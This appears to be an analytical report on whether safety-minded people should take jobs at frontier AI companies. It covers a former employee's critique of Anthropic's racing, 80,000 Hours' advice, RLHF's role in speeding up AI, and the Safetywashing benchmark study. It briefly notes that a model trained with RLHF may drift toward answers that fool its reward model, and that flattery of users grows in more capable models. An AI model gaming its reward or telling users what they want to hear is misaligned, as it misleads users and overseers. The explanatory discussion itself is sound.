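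Several commenters thought Ellen had forgotten about replaceability. One argued that if a safety-minded person declines a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing will continue almost as before. The same commenter thought even capabilities roles could be worth taking. An engineer may learn about projects that the safety team never sees, and colleagues may find it harder to dismiss warnings from someone whose job isn't safety.

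Ellen answered that the choice should be treated as a collective one. He thought that if 80,000 Hours and other organisations stopped recommending the companies and explained why, a whole community might begin to resist them. He said he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people take the jobs. An organised boycott could do more than one refusal, because the companies would lose many good applicants at once and find it harder to claim the support of people worried about AI. But a person who declines an offer when there is no boycott achieves only a small part of this. A successful boycott would also leave less capable people in charge of safeguards on very powerful models, which is acceptable only if the boycott slows the companies or leads governments to restrain them.

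### How trying to be the responsible company can backfire

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing his letter in November 2026, around the time of Jacob Coxon's much-publicised resignation (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Zarkesh did not hold a safety role as this report uses the term, so he is better placed to judge the company's direction than what its safety researchers achieve.

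He believes Anthropic's leaders founded it sincerely, because they wanted people who understood the dangers to be among those building AGI, and he is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. His criticism starts from that sincerity, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes another former employee as saying that many staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power.

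People who believe this will demand a very good reason before they do anything that could let a rival overtake them. Suppose a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by *s* because it allows more safety work, but would raise the chance that a rival takes the lead by *t*. If the chance of catastrophe is *q* with Anthropic in the lead and *r* with the rival in the lead, the delay is worthwhile only when

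*s* > *t* × (*r* − *q*)

The less careful Anthropic's leaders think their rivals are, the harder it is to justify slowing down. If they put *q* at 10 per cent, *r* at 30 per cent and *t* at 25 per cent, a delay is justified only if it reduces the danger by more than 5 percentage points. If they think the rival is nearly as careful as they are and put *r* at 12 per cent, the delay has to reduce the danger by more than half a percentage point.

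Zarkesh sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then they wanted to stay near the frontier without advancing it. Eventually they came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, as desirable. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions and reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it does not keep customers' data. Zarkesh counts both as safety policies that gave way to competition.

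Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. Its reason for racing is that it can't trust anyone else to lead, and a more generous view of OpenAI would weaken that reason. Individual employees have the same incentive, because it is painful to consider that work they are proud of may have done harm. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed Business Insider's account of the letter, he had described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there, but had not realised how its distrust might turn important partners into enemies. He now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

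Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, according to reporting carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The same reporting said Anthropic's staff knew the company's brand strategy as the "healthy alternative". The Decoder reported that Amodei also dismissed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon as "safety theater".

If people at Anthropic treat a rival's safety measures as tactics, cooperation becomes harder. This matters most for "pacing the frontier", the industry's term for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Any way of doing this would favour some companies over others, and some decisions would depend on judgement even with outside inspectors. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic's staff will always find reasonable objections to a proposal that would lose them their lead, and that they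 won't be able to tell how much competition has influenced those objections.

His main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies guard this information closely because it reveals how fast their models are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch", and IT之家 reported that he thought Amodei was dismissive in giving it only one sentence in an essay on pacing.

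But there are good reasons to be cautious about OpenAI's offer. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* (2026). Outsiders can't check the figures, because OpenAI calculated them from its own private code. Zarkesh himself says that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its competitive position. Distrust at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove bias. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic's staff dismissing a measure from OpenAI that they would praise from their own company.

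### What Anthropic's defenders can reply

Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks, and the precedents it set for transparency. He also calls some of its recent decisions "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company and has delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

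These decisions count against the simplest version of his theory, in which Anthropic never gives up any of its lead, but they are compatible with a version in which it does so only when the sacrifice is small. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), written by a sceptical engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see it begin. The engineer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. If so, that was a larger sacrifice than the six weeks.

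Nobody at Anthropic seems to have answered the letter publicly, but Amodei had replied to similar criticism in October. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, had listed actions he found hard to reconcile with its stated concerns, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, such as strictly filtering biological information, supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post about the exchange, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

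A list of sacrifices shows that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before profit, but not that it has avoided speeding up the AI race. Zarkesh thinks it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He doesn't estimate how much time has been lost or weigh that loss against the benefits he lists, so the letter gives reason to doubt that Anthropic does more good than harm but doesn't show that it does more harm.

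Anthropic's main defence is that slowing down would let less careful developers catch up. In a June 2026 blog post that Olson quotes, the company wrote that this "could leave everyone less safe". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the LessWrong user CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 expects that when AI becomes barely controllable and Anthropic wants to pause for alignment research, Anthropic will be less than a month ahead of its competitors. A lead that short would allow little extra research, so protecting it would be a weak reason not to slow down now.

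Amodei also responds that Congress should require every company to slow down. A law would depend less on Anthropic trusting OpenAI than a voluntary agreement would, which addresses part of Zarkesh's concern. But Anthropic still has to support a law that might make it lose its lead. Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill.

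Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he doesn't know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary. He applies this to Anthropic regardless of how much the company has sped up AI. By this standard, a company that races reluctantly should work as hard for an agreement to stop racing as it does on its next model.

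Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops. He urges his former colleagues there to spend more time talking to people at other companies, but doesn't tell them to resign. Someone who takes a safety role at Anthropic, keeps up friendships at OpenAI and is willing to tell managers when a rival's offer deserves a serious answer would be doing what he asks. His letter gives people a reason to avoid the company mainly if they doubt they could do that, or if their work would do more to keep Anthropic ahead than to make its models safer.

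## The view that it depends on the role, the company and the person

80,000 Hours's verdict on working at a frontier AI company is "it's complicated". It thinks a job at one of these companies could be the best option for some of its readers, but that other jobs there could do extreme harm. It published this review in June 2023 and revised it in August 2024, and the revised version was still online in September 2026.

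80,000 Hours kept its verdict in 2024 but made its advice stricter. Originally, it thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It listed the chance to shape a company's approach as one of the main advantages of joining, and thought many junior capabilities roles would do no harm. Over the next year, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Senior members of the Superalignment team resigned, reportedly because OpenAI had not given them the computing power it had promised. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to stop former employees from criticising it. 80,000 Hours now advises against joining a company mainly to influence its culture, and against taking most roles outside safety unless readers trust the company's leaders.

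80,000 Hours has ties to the companies it assesses. In a footnote, it discloses Karnofsky's connections to Anthropic and to its own largest funder. It also thanks Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind for comments on the review.

### What the experts advised

For the original review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and their full answers are in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. Roughly, four opposed such roles in most cases, five would accept them in many cases, and two thought it depended on the research. This split doesn't measure expert opinion, because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed with one another, and half of them didn't reply. 80,000 Hours later drew on two follow-up surveys, but the review gives no figures from them.

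One opponent argued that capabilities work uses up time that alignment researchers need. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has five years after AGI arrives before someone causes a catastrophe. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, but the other half would take them ten years before AGI arrived, so they couldn't solve the problem in time if AGI were less than ten years away.

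A respondent on the other side thought one more person would make little difference to the speed of AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by one six-thousandth. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a year of her work would bring AGI forward by about an hour and a half. The respondent expected the skills and influence she gained to matter much more. But another respondent said that top researchers account for a large share of all progress. If so, the effect of an average researcher is a poor guide to the effect of the people AI companies most want to hire.

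The respondent with the most unusual answer judged capabilities roles by whether they help the leading companies trust each other. On this view, an employee would justify her job if, without deceiving anyone, she made one company 1 per cent less inclined to expect betrayal by another, but 0.1 per cent might be too little. The respondent advised people who can't judge such effects to stay out of capabilities research. However, nobody can measure a 1 per cent change in trust between two companies, so in practice candidates would have to rely on an honest assessment of their own social skills.

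### How the effects differ between roles

80,000 Hours recommends some roles in alignment, security and governance and advises against most others. Each kind of job could reduce or raise risk.

| Role | How it could reduce risk | How it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes models more likely to do what people intend | Makes models easier to sell |
| Security | Stops criminals or governments from stealing models | Protects the company's lead and may encourage it to build more dangerous models |
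| Risk policy | Sets the tests and safeguards a model needs before release | Reassures outsiders about rules the company may later weaken |
| Public policy | Informs legislators about dangers and supports useful laws | Helps the company weaken laws that would restrain it |
| Applied engineering | Builds safeguards or useful products | Brings in revenue that pays for stronger models |
| Pretraining | Could help an unusually careful company stay ahead | Makes models more capable |
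| Sales and operations | Can help a safety team work with the rest of the company | Helps the whole company grow |

The company's character matters much more for some of these jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, because a thief might be worse. It thinks the opposite about communications, since good publicity helps such a company do more harm. Risk policy falls in between. Staff might write a responsible scaling policy, which is a company's published set of rules linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. This work is valuable only if the company follows the rules when they become expensive.

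Public policy staff have a conflict of interest, because they help write rules for their employer and its competitors. But 80,000 Hours thinks they often do useful work, and credits them with contributing to President Biden's executive order on AI safety. A candidate for such a job could ask which bills the company has opposed, and whether she would have to argue against a law she supports.

The review treats pretraining as more dangerous than applied engineering because 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that larger models, better data and better algorithms would drive most progress, and that work on a model after pretraining would mainly improve products. That view is now out of date, because since late 2024 companies have made models much better at reasoning through further training after pretraining. An engineer who does that training may be speeding up AI as much as a colleague in pretraining.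 An engineer who adapts a finished model for hospitals probably isn't, although her product still earns the company money.

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. It allows exceptions, such as alignment research that speeds up AI but still reduces the danger overall. Another is work that speeds up progress at an unusually responsible company, which might keep less careful developers out, though a candidate would need good reason to think the company was responsible enough.

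Another possible exception is a "hardware overhang". If software progress stops for several years while chip makers keep expanding the supply of computing power, developers could advance very quickly once they start again. Researchers would then have less time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but are still safe. OpenAI has used a similar argument for developing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that Altman was also pursuing large ventures to increase computing power, which undermines the argument when it comes from him. The exception is also weak because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of chips, so their success increases the supply.

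Some people take a capabilities role to gain skills they can use in safety work later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Todd said that someone who becomes 20 per cent more productive after a year of training makes up for the lost year in four or five years. He was talking about retraining in general. Someone who spends that year making models more capable also has to make up for that harm, so she needs more than five years of useful safety work afterwards. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out taking a harmful job as a stepping stone, but it is wary of the argument and suggests looking for the same skills elsewhere.

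### Choosing a company and knowing oneself

80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to join a company that acknowledges catastrophic risks and has teams working on them. In 2024 it put OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind in this group, but not Meta. It also referred readers to AI Lab Watch, which scored the companies' safety practices and at the time ranked Anthropic first. These assessments are now more than two years old. The advice on how to assess a company, which has dated less, is to look at what it spends and which deals it signs rather than rely on its employees, who mostly work there because they believe in it.

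Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for taking safety seriously, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026). He left the industry within the year because he had concluded that even Anthropic couldn't responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. At Anthropic he specialised in training new models, so by 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb he should have taken the job only if he trusted the company a great deal. A security engineer with the same doubts about Anthropic would have had less reason to leave.

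80,000 Hours' advice also depends on the candidate. It wants people who understand the risks, question what they are told and can afford to resign. In 2023 it suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months. It advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to work at these companies.

### George the chemist

A job can do more good than harm and still be wrong to take. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a recent chemistry PhD who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who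 will pursue the research more zealously.

If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. His family would have an income, and the research would go more slowly than under his rival. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right. Judging only by outcomes makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. It also treats his opposition to weapons as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's. Williams thought that people who treat their deepest commitments this way lose their integrity, by which he meant the connection between their convictions and their actions.

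George's closest counterpart in AI is someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but takes a pretraining job so that an enthusiast doesn't get it. A safety researcher is more like a chemist hired by the weapons laboratory to prevent leaks. Her daily work is consistent with her convictions, even if her employer's main project isn't. Williams's objection therefore counts heavily against capabilities roles and less against safety roles, although some people would feel compromised by any job at such a company.

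George also has better information than a real candidate. In the story, it is a given that a keener chemist will take the job if he refuses. A real candidate usually hears about her possible replacement from someone who wants to hire her.

One could instead ask which policy everyone in George's position should follow. Suppose the laboratory has 100 posts and 130 chemists willing to fill them, 60 reluctant and 70 keen. It hires the reluctant chemists first, perhaps because they are better qualified. Each reluctant chemist does 8 units of harm, and each keen one 10.

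| Who refuses | Who gets the posts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 reluctant, 40 keen | 880 |
| One reluctant chemist | 59 reluctant, 41 keen | 882 |
| All the reluctant chemists | 70 keen, with 30 posts empty | 700 |

Each reluctant chemist is right that refusing alone would make things slightly worse, but if they all refused, the harm would fall by a fifth. Refusing together is the better policy when there are fewer than 88 keen chemists. With 100 keen chemists, it would raise the harm to 1,000, so all the reluctant chemists should accept.

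The moral question, like the practical one, therefore depends heavily on how many capable people would take the jobs without worrying about safety. Karnofsky thinks AI companies could replace most of their safety-minded staff with such people, which favours joining. Ellen's hope for a boycott makes sense only if the companies couldn't replace them. A boycott of safety roles would also give up the good that safety staff do, so the shortage of replacements would have to be much worse before refusing those roles became the better policy.

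Carlsmith refers to this kind of reasoning in his essay on joining Anthropic. Some decision theorists think people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. Carlsmith doesn't think this means Anthropic should stop building frontier AI, even if it would want every developer to stop. His reason is that some developers say they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic isn't also choosing for them. In the same way, George's policy covers only the other reluctant chemists, not the keen ones.

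Carlsmith accepts that, by default, an employee strengthens whatever her institution is already doing. He thinks anyone who sees her work as an exception should correct for bias and give weight to long-standing rules of thumb.

In its general advice on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours lists weapons development among those that probably do too much harm to justify, so it would presumably tell George to refuse. It thinks people should almost never take a job that directly causes serious harm, even for a greater good, because they may be overestimating the good or be wrong about ethics. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

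80,000 Hours makes an exception when the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harm, although it says people could reasonably set the figure anywhere from 10 to 1,000. If the harm is a side effect rather than the means of achieving the good, benefits two to five times as large may be enough. It also asks whether the people harmed have consented.

In 2023 it admitted that it didn't know how capabilities roles fit these tests. Someone who joins a pretraining team to help a careful company win the race is using acceleration as a means to her goal, so she should meet the higher standard. For an alignment researcher, acceleration is a side effect. The public hasn't consented to the risk in either case, but alignment research may still be justified. If it lowers the overall danger, it protects the same people it exposes to risk, and most of them would presumably want it done.

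### When everyone thinks they are the exception

One weakness of advice that depends on circumstances is that almost anyone can believe the circumstances favour them. For example, Coxon said staff at Anthropic believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Companies can reason the same way. Alberto, in the September 2026 essay *The Singularity Paradox*, describes Anthropic as founded to stop OpenAI winning, and OpenAI as founded to stop DeepMind. This simplifies their history, but each company did present itself as a safer alternative.

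Even without self-deception, mistakes could do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 people are considering jobs at AI companies, and only 20 of them would do more good than harm there. Four in five people in each group judge their own case correctly. Sixteen of the 20 would then join, but so would 16 of the other 80, so half the recruits would have made a mistake. If high pay led 32 of the 80 to join instead of 16, two thirds of the recruits would have made a mistake.

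Now suppose the jobs are all safety roles, and 60 of the 100 people would do good. With the same accuracy, 48 people would join rightly and 8 would join wrongly. Judging case by case works much better here because most of the jobs are worth doing. This supports something close to a blanket refusal for capabilities roles and individual judgement for safety roles, provided that safety roles usually do good, which Ellen denies.

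Candidates can also make fewer mistakes by relying on facts that an outsider can check, such as what a safety team has published, whether the company used its work, and how many people have moved from it to product teams. But 80,000 Hours also asks candidates whether they are less sensitive than average to social pressure, and most people who want the job will probably think they are. Its test for roles outside safety is even easier to pass. It tells readers to avoid these roles unless they trust the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good, and thousands of people at Anthropic would presumably say they do.

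### Conditions for leaving

80,000 Hours suggests that people who join an AI company keep friends outside it, spend time with outside safety researchers, avoid depending on their salary and watch for changes to their job. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles during the hiring process.

Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, but that he would need approval to write about his work there. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He hopes that if he decides the job was a mistake, he will admit it and leave.

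The condition about writing is more useful than the last one because other people can see whether he is still publishing. If the job changes his judgement, a promise to leave when he changes his mind gives little protection. A recruit could write down conditions for leaving that don't depend on how she feels later, such as her manager moving her to product work for more than three months, or the company releasing a model without a safeguard its own policy requires. She could give the list to an adviser with no stake in the company and agree to discuss it every six months. Confidentiality rules may prevent her from telling the adviser everything, so she should include some conditions that outsiders can observe.

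Regular reviews also help because the best use of someone's time can change quickly. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) advised AI company staff to ask whether their project was still their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or make it safer, and to move immediately if it wasn't. It now offers career advice specifically for these employees, and tells them in *What should you do next?* that their influence "may disappear soon". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (November 2026), Wiblin wants staff to object loudly to bad decisions and sometimes to quit and speak out. So a recruit's list could include when she would complain, as well as when she would resign.

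Neither 80,000 Hours nor Carlsmith offers evidence that such precautions work. Some people do leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But a resignation doesn't show that planning ahead helped someone leave, and people who privately promise to leave and then stay rarely announce it.

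A training programme such as MATS could test this by asking all its alumni who join AI companies to write down what would make them leave, assigning a random half of them an outside adviser who keeps a copy, and interviewing everyone two years later. Even with too few people for a firm result, the programme would learn how often those conditions arose and what people did in response.

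## How much safety-minded people have sped up AI development

Safety-minded people can speed up AI development by founding or funding companies, by doing research that makes models more capable, or by taking jobs building them. Estimates of the speedup range from hours to years, largely because some are for a single employee at a large company and others are for the decision to start the company.

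Acceleration does harm when safety research can't keep pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats AI as safe only while the most capable system a developer has built is less capable than the most capable one it could build safely. Racing makes systems more capable and can also slow progress in building them safely. If companies replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Competition also gives companies a reason to assign more of their staff and AI systems to capabilities work.

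### Founding and funding the companies

In 2025 Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had behaved as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. He relied heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, and warned readers that he was presenting one side of the case.

In this account, the acceleration began with a safety project. In 2017 Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI was teaching AI systems to follow human preferences, and he wanted to try this with a model that could discuss human values. OpenAI's first GPT language model was too weak, so he and its creator, Alec Radford, trained larger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Four of Anthropic's seven future founders also helped write a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data, parameters and computing power.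 Hao reports that some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the resulting model, to allow time to make it safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within months.

Amodei's group expected someone else to build such models soon anyway, but Ellen doubts it. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, but Google's leaders accepted a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Hao also concluded that Chinese companies would not have paid for such an expensive project before ChatGPT showed that it could make money. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

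Google's hesitation is good evidence that OpenAI changed the date, but it doesn't show how long Google would have waited. Safety-minded people also weren't solely responsible for OpenAI's work. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Sam Altman wanted to take big risks too. If OpenAI brought dangerous AI forward by two years, and there was a one in four chance that it would not have scaled up its models without Amodei's group, the group's expected contribution was six months. Both numbers are invented, but a realistic estimate needs both the size of the speedup and the chance that it depended on the group. Ellen's "few years" covers only the size of the speedup.

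Safety-minded donors and investors also helped the companies early on. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk, invested in DeepMind and later, alongside Moskovitz, in Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, put $500 million into the next round. Ellen thinks Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made OpenAI respectable among safety researchers and kept it going after Elon Musk, its biggest backer, left. The respectability may have mattered more than the money, since Microsoft invested far more, $1 billion, in 2019.

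Whether field-building is to blame for this depends on how many of its indirect effects one counts. Some critics hold it responsible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because its ideas, donors and recruits helped create them. Defenders reply that anyone who counts harms this broadly has to count benefits the same way. People in AI safety took the danger seriously long before it was profitable or fashionable, and have a public record of trying to deal with it, so politicians and journalists now have someone credible to consult. Company safety teams and outside evaluators also owe a great deal to field-building.

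The defenders are right that both sides should be counted equally broadly, but one side may still be larger. If the companies brought dangerous AI forward by years, a respected group of advisers may not make up for it. A funder choosing what to support in 2026 can ask whether a programme places people where they will be rewarded for building stronger AI or for helping others understand it accurately. A policy fellowship in Congress is more likely to do the latter than a course that prepares engineers for jobs at AI companies.

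### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic at first tried to limit how much it sped up AI development. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Anthropic felt able to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed.

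In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would build a model ten times more capable than the best available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic later released some features before OpenAI did, including, in October 2024, an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these releases was a major advance on what rivals had. But by October 2026 Amodei was arguing that Anthropic could influence its rivals far more effectively from the frontier, which is consistent with the change of strategy Zarkesh described in his letter.

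Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. One company's restraint can delay a technology only until a rival releases something similar. By waiting, Anthropic may also have lost the chance to shape how the public first encountered chatbots, though nobody knows whether it would have done this better than OpenAI.

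### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Amodei's team wanted to try on language models. A model trained only to predict the next words in a text may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF makes it behave more like an assistant.

A company usually starts by having people write good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A separate "reward model" learns from these rankings to give each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers the one that scored *a* is modelled as

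1 ÷ (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ)

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Finally, the company trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that maximise

score − *β* × ln(*p*/*p*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability that it would have done so before this stage, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for changing. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards strange answers that happen to fool the reward model.

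In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For these users, RLHF improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. It made the smaller model better at doing what people asked, but not more knowledgeable than GPT-3.

Christiano, who led much of the early research on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it shortly after ChatGPT appeared in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He also thought that RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, because training a model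 to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not the top ten. He thought it might have raised the pace of progress by a few tenths of a per cent and made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Although he was judging his own work and later became a trustee of Anthropic, his estimate is specific enough for others to dispute.

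One reader argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained on good examples of dialogue instead would have had much the same effect.

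The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained the newer text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another reader, who had tried text-davinci-002 and then ChatGPT, found ChatGPT far better at conversation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training. The first reader later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, as an example of what companies get without RLHF. But this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and poor training data could also explain its behaviour.

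Christiano and his critic ended the exchange closer than they had first seemed. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and his critic thought 8 to 16. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF itself sped up AGI by at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and even the higher estimates are well below the years of acceleration that Ellen attributes to OpenAI.

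Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it also means that he can't dismiss the harm by saying that companies would have developed RLHF anyway. If he brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers could build on it a year earlier, but companies could also sell products that use it a year earlier. His work did good overall only if the benefit to safety research outweighed the harm from the companies' faster progress.

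### Whether safety research is distinct from capabilities research

Other safety research may be easier to separate from capabilities than RLHF is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked more generally whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard tests) are simply the more capable ones. Several of them worked at CAIS, which also commissioned the estimates of research years.

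Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation in the models' results as possible, which was 71 per cent. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so that the most capable model is the least safe.

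| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by users | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
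| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

On about half the benchmarks, scores closely tracked how capable the models were. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think it also happens when well-known safety researchers publish ordinary capabilities work, or when applicants describe such work as safety research to win grants.

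The correlations compare finished models, so they can't show what caused a score to rise or how much safety research has sped up AI. Someone might make a model more truthful without making it any better at mathematics, for example. The results are more useful for choosing a project. If a problem shrinks as models get larger, companies will probably solve much of it without safety researchers' help. Flattery and dangerous knowledge of weapons increased in more capable models, so a researcher who works on those problems is more likely to contribute something companies wouldn't.

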